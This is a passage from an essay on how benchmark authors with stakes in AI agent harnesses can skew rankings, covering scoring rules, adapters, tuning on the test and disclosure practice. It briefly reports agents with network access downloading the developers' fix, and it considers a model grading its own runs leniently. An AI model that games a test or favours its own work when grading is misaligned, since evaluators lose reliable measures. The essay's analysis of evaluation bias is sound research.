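| OpenClaw | 45.2 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| Pi | 45.2 | 61.9 | 46.4 |
| Hermes | 45.1 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
| Codex | 45.0 | 62.7 | 45.2 |
| Claude Code | 42.9 | 59.7 | 44.6 |

If the runs affected by the missing files didn't count, Pi would lead by a point, and most of Claude Code's deficit would disappear. The missing files also affect the order of models within a harness. In Claude Code, Gemini 4 Carbon is 1.3 points behind Astra in the published results, but would be about 6 points ahead without these runs.

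A run without files should count if the agent gave up or forgot to save its work, since that is a failure of the model and harness, but not if the connection to the model broke, which is a failure of the test. Gemini's runs in Pi also recorded no token counts, and its score there fell from 61.3% at low effort to 46.0% at high effort, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of ability. Koc and colleagues don't explain the missing files, but they do check how those runs affect the safety results. Claude Code's rate of failing safety criteria was 3.0 percentage points higher than Codex's, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points when they excluded runs without files.

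I see no sign that anyone chose the criteria or the rule on missing files to help OpenClaw. But of the three rankings, only the published one puts OpenClaw first, so someone who wanted that result could have got it without falsifying anything.

### EvoX's lead of two results

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, report a similar near-tie but emphasize their harness's lead much more. They work at EvoMap, which develops the EvoX harness, and compared it with Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, Pi and Prime Agent, using six models and 132 tasks from five existing benchmarks.

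EvoX solved 56.2% and Pi 55.9%, followed by Claude Code at 55.3%, Hermes at 54.4%, Prime Agent at 50.4% and Codex at 49.6%. The percentages cover 691 pairs of task and model, so EvoX succeeded on 388 and Pi on 386. The paper describes a method for calculating confidence intervals but gives none for EvoX's lead over Pi. If the two had different outcomes on only a tenth of the pairs, chance would typically move the two-pair gap by about eight pairs.

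EvoX's lead over Pi depends on one scoring rule. Zhang, Sun and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent finishes the work but is still running when time expires. This happened four times with EvoX and six times with Pi. If those runs had counted as successes, the two harnesses would have tied at 392.

But not all the rules favour EvoX. Zhang, Sun and colleagues accept finished work when a run reaches its spending limit, which a team looking for the most flattering rules would not have done. If they had rejected it, EvoX would have lost 12 successes and Pi 18, and EvoX's lead would have grown from two to eight.

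The time limit probably mattered more than either rule. It ended 113 of Pi's runs and 53 of EvoX's, which all counted as failures. Both harnesses had the same limit, but a longer one would have given Pi more chances to catch up. An author who sets a limit based on experience with one harness may not notice that a rival often needs more time.

The ranking is also open to doubt because Zhang, Sun and colleagues dropped 101 of the 792 planned pairs of task and model (132 × 6), each because at least one harness had no valid result. Comparing every harness on the same tasks is sound practice, but someone has to decide whether the agent or the test caused each failed run, and the paper does not report how often each harness caused an exclusion. The lead was two pairs, so the 101 missing pairs could easily reverse the order.

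Other parts of the design limit EvoMap's influence. EvoMap took roughly the first 28 eligible tasks from each benchmark, which left less room for choosing favourable tasks than writing new ones would have. It also sent model requests through shared software that checked the reasoning settings and output limits each harness actually used. It reports that Claude Code led on Claude Opus 5 and Codex led on GPT-6 Astra, while EvoX led on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose makers had no harness in the comparison.

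### How a poor connection can hide a good harness

For each harness, a benchmark needs an adapter, which is code that gives the harness the task and collects the result. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, measured how much the adapter can affect the score. They ran the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw on 350 coding tasks, with a minimal adapter and then with a complete one. In the June version of the paper, the score rose from 19.1% to 73.4%, which is the gap that Liu and Han cite. In the later version, which averages three runs, it rose from 19.3% to 71.2%.

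With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes in its final reply as a diff, a text format that lists altered lines and their positions. One wrong line number can make a diff unusable, and 69.1% of the diffs failed to apply. With the complete adapter, the agent edited the files directly, and the benchmark's software produced the diff from the edited files. Fewer than 1.5% of these diffs failed to apply.

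Among the diffs that applied in the June version, about 62% solved the task with the minimal adapter and about 75% with the complete one. Most of the 54-point difference therefore clearly came from the format of the answer, not from the agent's programming. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the diff format, because the complete adapter also prepared the folder and gave clearer instructions.

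No careful tester would publish a rival's score if two thirds of its answers were unreadable. Smaller faults are more dangerous because a rival that loses 4 points to a bad adapter looks like a slightly worse harness. The missing program that lowered Claude Code's Terminal-Bench score by 5.5 points was a fault of this size. Developers will usually notice such a problem in their own harness, since they know roughly what it should score, but may never notice it in someone else's.

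Koc and colleagues reduced this risk by running every harness as its developers ship it, with its default tools. But this setup isn't neutral, because some of the testers decide what one of the harnesses ships with. Default settings also serve different purposes in different products, and those of a coding tool are designed for users who want code.

Settings outside the harness can also change how models rank. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their coding tasks still contained the project's later history, including the developers' fix. They ran nine models in OpenClaw before and after removing that history. On the 300 affected tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT-5.5 lost about a point at most and ended at 78.0%. Opus went from leading GPT-5.5 by around 6 points to trailing it by 1.3. The later history came with the original test environments and wasn't included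 to help Anthropic.

### Developing a harness on the test itself

Testing and fixing a harness repeatedly on one benchmark can lead to the hill-climbing that Epoch AI warns against. Zheng and colleagues automated this process with a method called Meta-Harness. They gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the source code of GenericAgent, an open-source harness of about 3,700 lines, along with the harness's scores and full logs on all 350 tasks. The model looked for patterns in the failures and rewrote part of the harness. They then scored the new version on the same 350 tasks.

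The harness's developers forbade DeepSeek to mention particular tasks or projects in the code, and they checked every change by hand. This prevents the crudest kind of cheating. But they kept no tasks back for a final test, so, as they acknowledge, they can't show whether the new version would do better on other tasks. They also ran the new harness with two other models to test whether the improvement works beyond DeepSeek, but only on the tasks used for development.

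Writing the new version took about eight minutes and cost less than ten cents, and testing it cost about $13. At that price, a developer could try fifty versions for less than some single evaluations cost. Selecting the best of them would raise the score even if none were an improvement. If all fifty were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest would typically be about 3.4 points above the average, which is more than the leads of OpenClaw and EvoX.

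It is unclear whether EvoMap did anything like this. It tested a build of EvoX labelled "pre.93", and the paper doesn't say whether earlier builds had run on the same benchmarks. OpenClaw's version number suggests a release on 5 October, a month before ShellBench's runs began, so its maintainers did not adjust the tested version in response to those results, though they could adjust later versions. Koc and colleagues plan to publish only 20 of the 100 tasks, so developers of other harnesses will not be able to practise on the remaining 80.

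### A contestant as grader

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote ShellBench's scenarios, made trial runs that helped reviewers judge each task's difficulty and fairness, and graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It was also tested on the benchmark and finished third, 1.1 points behind Astra and 2.7 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

A model may give too high a score to work that resembles its own, for example because it repeats a mistake it made when doing the task. If Sol misread an ambiguous voucher when choosing a restaurant, it may well misread it again when checking the answer. A 3-point advantage would be enough to explain Sol's lead over Gemini. Astra and the small model GPT-6 Luna might benefit too, since OpenAI made them as well as Sol.

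Sol's trial runs could have put it at a disadvantage. If reviewers rejected tasks that Sol solved too easily, the remaining tasks are harder for Sol than for a model that had no part in the selection. The same applies to Claude Opus 5.5, which was also used in trial runs. The paper does not describe the reviewers' rule precisely enough to tell whether this happened.

To check the grading, Koc and colleagues had people judge 290 individual decisions without seeing Sol's verdicts. They established a human verdict for 278, and Sol's verdict matched it 89.9% of the time. People confirmed 186 of Sol's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Under all-or-nothing grading, one wrong fail makes the whole run fail, so some of the failed runs should probably have passed. In a separate test, Sol graded 40 unchanged pieces of work several times and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

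These checks show that Sol is a usable but imperfect grader, but they don't show whether it favours its own runs. Koc and colleagues chose which decisions to check by type of criterion and by verdict, not by the model that did the work, and they report no separate agreement rate for Sol's runs. Regrading a few hundred runs from the leading models with another company's judge would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

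Any leniency Sol showed towards itself should have little effect on the ranking of harnesses, because Sol was tested in all five and the leniency would raise all their scores. Sol also did its grading in Pi, one of the harnesses being compared. This probably didn't matter either, since Sol was checking the files that agents left behind and not their conversations.

### What the authors choose to show

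Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that EvoX beats the average of the other five harnesses by about 3 points. This is true, but the average includes Prime Agent and Codex, which scored much lower than the rest. By the same method, Pi beats the average of its five rivals by 2.7 points. The abstract does not mention that the runner-up was 0.3 points behind EvoX.

They also examined 22 of EvoX's successes in detail, including 15 where at least four of the other harnesses had failed. In eight of the 15, EvoX had checked its work more thoroughly. These cases can suggest how EvoX succeeds, but showing that it is more thorough in general would require the same examination of tasks where EvoX failed and other harnesses succeeded.

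Koc and colleagues published several results that are unfavourable to OpenClaw. Its median run took 2.86 minutes, compared with 1.31 in Pi, and its average cost was the highest of the five harnesses at $0.53 per run, compared with $0.29 in Pi. Their conclusion also mentions that Codex ranks first when they drop certain criteria. They do highlight that OpenClaw's scores stay closest to each model's average over the five harnesses, but they also published the scores of all 59 pairs, so readers can judge how much that result matters.

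A developer whose harness comes fifth has little reason to publish the comparison, and a seller like Morph can release only the runs that suit its product. Published comparisons by harness authors will therefore overstate how good their harnesses are, even if each one is honest.

### OpenClaw in an outsider's benchmark

*Harness-Bench* provides a check on ShellBench's result for OpenClaw, because it tests OpenClaw among its seven harnesses and was run by people with no stated connection to it, from Peking University and the company Qiyuan Tech. The figures here are from the paper's current version, dated October 2026, in which each model-harness pair attempted each task once. The 300 tasks involve office work, software and business records, and code rather than a model grades them.

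| Harness | Average score | Tasks with full credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 66.3 | 27.0% | $0.242 |
| Hermes | 65.8 | 26.6% | $0.244 |
| OpenClaw | 65.5 | 27.1% | $0.153 |
| Claude Code | 65.5 | 24.6% | $0.174 |
| Codex | 65.3 | 23.8% | $0.222 |
| Goose | 62.0 | 26.1% | $0.277 |
| Nanobot | 59.7 | 24.1% | $0.435 |

OpenClaw ties for third on the average score, which gives partial credit. It comes first on the share of tasks with full credit, which is closer to ShellBench's all-or-nothing pass rate, but its lead over OpenCode is about three runs out of 2,922, so this is another tie. Still, an outside team also placed OpenClaw among the best harnesses, just ahead of Hermes and a few points ahead of Claude Code. OpenClaw evidently didn't need favourable treatment from ShellBench's maintainers to finish near the top.

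OpenClaw was the cheapest harness in *Harness-Bench*, which was run by outsiders, and the most expensive in ShellBench. The two teams used different tasks, mostly different models, and probably different versions of OpenClaw, so either result could be right for its own test.

Zheng and colleagues' results are less stable. In the June version of their paper, OpenClaw led with both models, 2.3 and 3.4 points ahead of Hermes, based on a single run of each. In the later version, which has three runs and a third model, Hermes leads with all three models. Their company, TokenRhythm, makes a different harness, OpenSquilla, which they left out of the ranking and used only to check a shorter version of the benchmark. A stake in OpenClaw can't explain why it came first in June. Chance or changes to the test are more likely explanations.

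### What harness authors can say in reply

People who develop a harness know how to run it properly. An outsider who used something like Zheng and colleagues' minimal adapter to connect OpenClaw would report that it fails four tasks out of five. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake would also exclude most of the people who can recognise a bad set-up, such as the Anthropic employee who supplied the correction to HAL's CORE-Bench score.

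This is a good argument for trusting the score that developers report for their own harness, as long as they didn't tune the harness on the test. It isn't a reason to trust the scores they report for rival harnesses. When developers run every harness themselves, their expertise makes their own harness's score more accurate, but it also makes the comparison less equal because the rival harnesses don't benefit from it.

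Harness authors can also reply that readers don't have to trust them if the data are open. Koc and colleagues' tables support this well, because they give the exact version of every harness and the score of every pair at every effort level. The recalculation without missing files used only these tables. A paper that printed only the five averages would have hidden the problem with Gemini in Pi. A complete grid also makes it harder for authors to leave out a model that does badly in their harness.

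But complete tables don't show how many hours the team spent on each adapter, which criteria it considered and dropped, or how many runs it made before the published ones. Koc and colleagues also release only combined grades for the 10,620 runs on the public tasks, so outsiders can rerun those tasks but can't regrade the original answers.

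## What disclosure rules ask for and what they leave out

Readers of a comparison like ShellBench need to know how the testers configured each harness, including its tools, memory and time limits. They also need to know who wrote the harnesses, who paid for the tests and who gains from the result. The most detailed reporting standard proposed for agent benchmarks would let testers describe every setting without disclosing that they sell one of the harnesses.

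### Seven layers and no authors

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a form that sorts a harness's settings into seven layers. The last column of the table below gives a case from earlier sections where the information mattered.

| Layer | What the card covers | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Agents with network access downloaded the developers' fix |
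| Tool | Tools, request formats, error messages | WarpGrep brought in a second trained model |
| Context | Context limit, summaries, search, lasting memory | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Scheduling | Main loop, stopping rule, retries, rollback | OpenCode stopped when replies exceeded the length limit |
| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, whether others can audit a failure | Some ShellBench runs left no files, and nobody has explained why |
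| Verification | Reading of outputs, self-checks, validation of the final patch | Most diffs from OpenClaw's minimal adapter failed to apply |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | No case so far |

Zhang and colleagues fill in a seven-line card for their own full harness, but they need a 25-row table to specify their three harnesses well enough for others to repeat the experiment. One row shows that the minimal harness accepted an empty patch (no change to the code), while the other two could reject it. This difference may account for some of the minimal harness's failures, but readers couldn't infer it from the card.

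The seventh layer, governance, covers what the agent may do on the computer. Neither the card nor the appendix that lists its fields has a place for who wrote the harness, who funded the work or whether anyone sells part of it. The fields also omit the harness's version, the wording of its prompt and the number of earlier versions the testers tried. Two companies could therefore submit identical cards even if one had tuned its harness over fifty versions and the other had tried only two.

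A card would list WarpGrep as a search tool without mentioning that Morph sells it. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not address "adversarial harness selection", where a tester picks whichever harness gives the desired result. The card describes only the harness the tester chose to publish.

### What authors have to declare

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose any potential conflict of interest in producing or reporting a test's results. It also proposes that they explain the test's purpose, method, model settings and limitations.

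The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to declare who funded a paper and any competing interests, which it defines as related financial activities outside the submitted work. Authors put this declaration in the acknowledgements and omit it from the anonymous version sent to reviewers. The omission is reasonable, because a statement such as "we maintain OpenClaw" would identify the authors, but it means reviewers assess a ranking of harnesses without knowing whether the authors wrote the winner. An unpaid maintainer of an open-source harness may also have no financial interest to declare, even though ranking first would greatly help their reputation.

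*EIO-Agents* (2026), a paper about recording the results of agent tests, has a separate conflict-of-interest statement. The paper discloses there that its author is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company that created and maintains both EIO-Agents and the evaluation harness behind the paper's reference data. It adds that EIO-Agents is open-source and runs without the company's products. The statement is clearer than ShellBench's scattered disclosures, but it doesn't identify which results the affiliation could have influenced.

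*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a higher standard for evaluators who work inside an AI company. It says they should at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the outcome. People who rank their own harness can't fully meet this standard, because a good result brings them users whether or not anyone pays them for it. The paper also considers it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to an AI company, which makes disclosure more important.

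In a post about their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues connect evaluators' independence to funding, access to models and freedom from retaliation. An evaluator could have all three and still have written one of the harnesses being tested.

### ARC Prize and its donors

ARC Prize discloses much of both kinds of information. Under its current policy, it labels results from its two harnesses separately, publishes its testing code and model settings, and posts replays of the games. It also promises to say when it leaves out a level of reasoning effort and to explain why.

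ARC Prize also takes money from the industry it tests. In November 2025, it announced its first donations from AI laboratories, five in all. The money was for more and better games in ARC-AGI-3, as well as the software behind them and wider use by researchers. ARC Prize said that donating "does not impact verification scoring for donors" and that all five had accepted its standard testing policy.

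*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that evaluators lose their independence when their revenue comes from the companies they evaluate. It compares this with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. ARC Prize is less exposed to this risk because its donors fund a shared benchmark rather than individual scores. But a foundation that hopes for further donations still has some reason to avoid upsetting its donors.

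Under its policy, ARC Prize publishes the names of its donors, gives them no access to hidden games and doesn't let them delay results. Board members and staff who own shares in a laboratory, advise it or have a pending job offer from it must disclose the interest and stay out of decisions about that laboratory. A panel of academics reviews the policy and the testing method. The announcement listed four members, who were to audit the method. The current policy lists three and describes a high-level review that doesn't cover every result.

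Outsiders can check some of this. If they have the budget, they can run the public games with ARC Prize's code and see whether the scores are similar. They can also watch a replay and count the moves, or compare a model's release date with the date of its score, since the policy is to publish scores within 30 days of release. But they can't rerun the hidden games or confirm that a staff member stayed out of a decision, and the Provider Adapter depends on compaction that happens on OpenAI's servers.

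If a donor had seen hidden games, its models might do unusually well on them compared with the public ones. ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on the two sets, partly to detect such exposure. But when it verifies outside submissions for ARC-AGI-3, it accepts gaps of up to 15 points, so the check would catch only a large leak.

Written rules also let outsiders spot exceptions. Every Astra run cost more than the policy's $10,000 cap, and ARC Prize's index of results lacks the harness labels promised in the policy. Neither lapse suggests that ARC Prize favoured OpenAI, and the spending cap may be out of date. A sentence explaining the exception would help readers more than another assurance that donations have no influence.

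### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is an example of late disclosure, though the conflict involved a company competing on the benchmark rather than a harness's author. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, and the first four versions of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. A fifth version of the paper appeared that day and thanked OpenAI for its support.

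A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Press coverage soon followed, including *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

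Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu, replying to the LessWrong post, wrote that the contract had prevented the organization from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access. According to the later clarification, Epoch AI had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract forbade only naming the company, and Besiroglu mentions telling some of the mathematicians that a lab was funding the work. He called the failure to tell everyone a mistake.

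He also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several commenters replied that a company can still use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model without training on it. Harness authors do the same when they keep whichever version of their harness scores highest on the test. A rival without the problems can't do this, so the arrangement could favour OpenAI even if it kept its promise. These accounts contain no evidence that o3's score was false. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed it was legitimate but would not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems it had not seen.

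Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page with scores for the hardest problems, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a fuller statement. The same page includes the full prompt, the token limits and a link to the code, so readers can check both the configuration and the interests involved. On its *FrontierMath* page for a newer set of open problems, Epoch AI offers access to the solution-checking programs for a fee and promises not to give any company exclusive access.

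Epoch AI's *Funders* page goes further than most conference declarations. It lists donations with their amounts, work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's investment of some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. But it gives no amounts for the contracts, and Epoch AI may omit contracts under $30,000. One entry is a "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI in 2026, the year in which Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Epoch AI may have had good reasons to involve OpenAI, which owned the questions, but the entry doesn't explain what OpenAI did, which readers would want to know when comparing its models with others on the corrected set.

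### The moving figures in Astra's launch post

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post of 3 September 2026, claims 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening paragraph without naming a harness there. Other figures in the post changed during its first day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies:

| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Evening of 4 September |
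|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The changes in the mathematics scores amount to only a few problems. Tier 4 has 43 problems, but the published scores exclude two that are public. The percentages match whole numbers of problems out of the remaining 41, so Fable apparently went from 36 solved problems to 32 and then to 34, while Sol went from 34 to 33 and back, and Astra stayed at 40. Different runs or settings could easily produce changes of this size, but readers couldn't tell whether the runs or the settings had changed.

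OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said its corrections gave the best estimates of the available models' performance, and that Sol's higher ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

The ARC-AGI-3 figure also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the post. OpenAI probably replaced the score at its top effort setting with the best score at any setting. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort in the Provider Adapter, and a note on OpenAI's post states that its scores are the maximum at any effort. Reporting the best score is a legitimate way to show what a model can do, though the best of several runs is partly due to luck.

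TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured Astra. That is fair for the version that became widely visible late on the first afternoon, but by the next evening the changes were more mixed. Fable was still about two problems below its first mathematics score, but Fable and Claude Opus 5 had each gained between 1 and 2 points on a health benchmark. The higher ExploitBench figure for Sol made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller.

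Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model version, settings, harness and grading are often still changing just before a launch. He proposed that companies report what changed whenever they revise a score. A useful note would give the old and new scores, the setting that changed and the reason. Epoch AI already does something similar for FrontierMath, reporting how many problems it corrected and removed and linking to the previous version.

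Such notes can't cover scores that a company discarded before publishing anything. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better numbers. To judge whether a company did this, a reader would need the number of runs as well as a history of the published score.

### What medicine found about sponsors and disclosure

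Medical researchers have studied sponsorship in far more detail. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, these ratios would imply about 64% and 67% for the sponsored ones.

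Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. A Harness Card is also a check on method, so a biased comparison could probably pass it too.

When rival companies test the same drugs against each other, it is less convincing to explain sponsors' favourable results by saying that companies sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. This closely resembles the invented case in which two AI companies each run both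 models in their own harness and each report a lead. The size of the medical effect can't be applied to harness comparisons, because the methods and the stakes differ.

Disclosure is supposed to let readers correct for such bias, but experiments suggest they find this difficult. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar after hearing from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the other person guessed too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse, raising the average from about $17 to about $18.

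Benchmark authors can't choose a score as freely as those advisers chose a price. The experiment is more relevant to choices with no clear right answer, such as what time limit to set or how to treat missing files.

Readers can also discount good evidence along with bad. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in funder and rigour. The doctors trusted trials less when a company had funded them, and they marked down the rigorous ones about as much as the weak ones.

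Disclosure sometimes makes no visible difference. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which only some reviewers saw the authors' disclosures. Those reviewers rated the papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.70 for the rest.

Despite these experiments, conflicts should still be disclosed, because readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about. But the experiments suggest that a general warning is too broad. Someone who reads that OpenClaw's maintainers helped write ShellBench may distrust the whole paper, including its comparison of models, in which the maintainers had no obvious stake. A disclosure should identify the results that the conflict could affect. It should also come with measures that reduce the bias, so that readers have less to correct for.

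### Which remedy removes which bias

| Remedy | What it prevents or exposes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | Choosing limits, criteria or exclusions after seeing the scores | The chosen settings may suit one harness |
| Hidden tasks | Developing a harness on the test | The benchmark's authors know the tasks |
| Adapters reviewed by rival developers | Faulty connections and unsuitable defaults | Rivals may lack time, or tune for the test |
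| Independent reruns | Lucky, selected or false scores | A rerun repeats any fault in the set-up |
| Publication of every cell | Leaving out awkward models and harnesses | Earlier runs and discarded versions stay private |

Fixing the settings in advance works best with a record of later changes, because plans often meet unforeseen problems. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of automatic graders with human judgements on 2,160 agent runs, used a labelling guideline fixed in advance and kept both its change history and the original labels beside the final ones. With a similar record for EvoX, readers could check whether EvoMap had seen the two-result lead when it decided how to score agents still running at the deadline. The record would not address the effect of the time limit itself, which cut off twice as many of Pi's runs as EvoX's.

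OpenClaw's maintainers helped write ShellBench, so they may know its 80 private tasks, which developers of rival harnesses can't see or practise on. Nothing suggests that they have used this knowledge. They could remove the doubt by handing the private tasks to people with no role in any of the harnesses, or by commissioning new tasks for future releases.

Review by rival developers could catch small adapter faults that don't show in a table of scores, because the developers of the losing harness might recognise them in its logs. Each team should have the same number of attempts to fix its adapter, on practice tasks that don't count towards the result, so that the review doesn't become another chance to tune the harness on the test. If a team doesn't respond, the benchmark's authors should disclose that the team didn't check its adapter.

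Reruns can be cheap if they cover only a sample. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-evaluation as a potential conflict of interest and proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions, including at least one from each organisation per cycle. Any result outside the reported confidence interval would be flagged. Rerunning 2% of ShellBench's 53,100 individual runs would mean 1,062 runs and cost less than $600. But that gives about 212 runs for each harness, with a margin of error of around 9 points on the difference between two harnesses. Such a sample could expose a badly wrong score but couldn't settle whether OpenClaw or Pi should rank first.

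Publishing every cell prevents a tester from showing only the flattering results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* mentions that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A leaderboard could stop companies from showing only their best attempt if it required them to register each attempt before running it and then published them all.

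When a harness's own developers run a comparison, adapter review and full publication are probably the most useful pair. The review catches faults the developers had no reason to look for, and the full table lets outsiders test how the developers' choices affected the result, as ShellBench's tables did for the runs without files.

### A notice beside the ranking

Suppose that DeskTrial, a benchmark of office tasks, shares some authors with Tern, one of its five harnesses. The paper prints the disclosure notice directly below the ranking. The benchmark and its scores are invented.

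| Harness | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Tern | 48.1% |
| Harness B | 47.3% |
| Harness C | 46.9% |
| Harness D | 44.0% |
| Harness E | 41.5% |

> **Competing interests.** Two of this paper's eight authors wrote Tern, the harness ranked first here, and one of them works for Tern Labs, which sells it and paid for all runs. Both helped choose the time limit and had seen the hidden tasks before Tern's latest release. These interests affect every comparison between Tern and another harness, including its 0.8-point lead over second place, which is within the 2-point margin of error. They affect comparisons of models within one harness less, since no author has a stake in a model. We wrote the adapters for all four rival harnesses. The developers of three checked their adapters, and those of the fourth did not reply. The appendix gives every score, including those from runs we excluded.

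The notice gives readers a reason to doubt Tern's first place but not to dismiss the comparison of models. It also identifies the decisions that Tern's developers could have influenced, so a sceptic knows to rerun the test with a different time limit. It should name the harness whose developers did not reply, or mark it in the table, because a low score for that harness is weaker evidence than a low score for the others.

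A disclosure notice doesn't help people who see only the score. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's FrontierMath score but doesn't mention that OpenAI funded the benchmark, although Epoch AI's page does. Tern Labs would probably advertise its first place without the 120-word notice below the table. DeskTrial could make the conflict harder to leave out by stating it in the table's title, for example "Harness ranking, run by Tern's developers".
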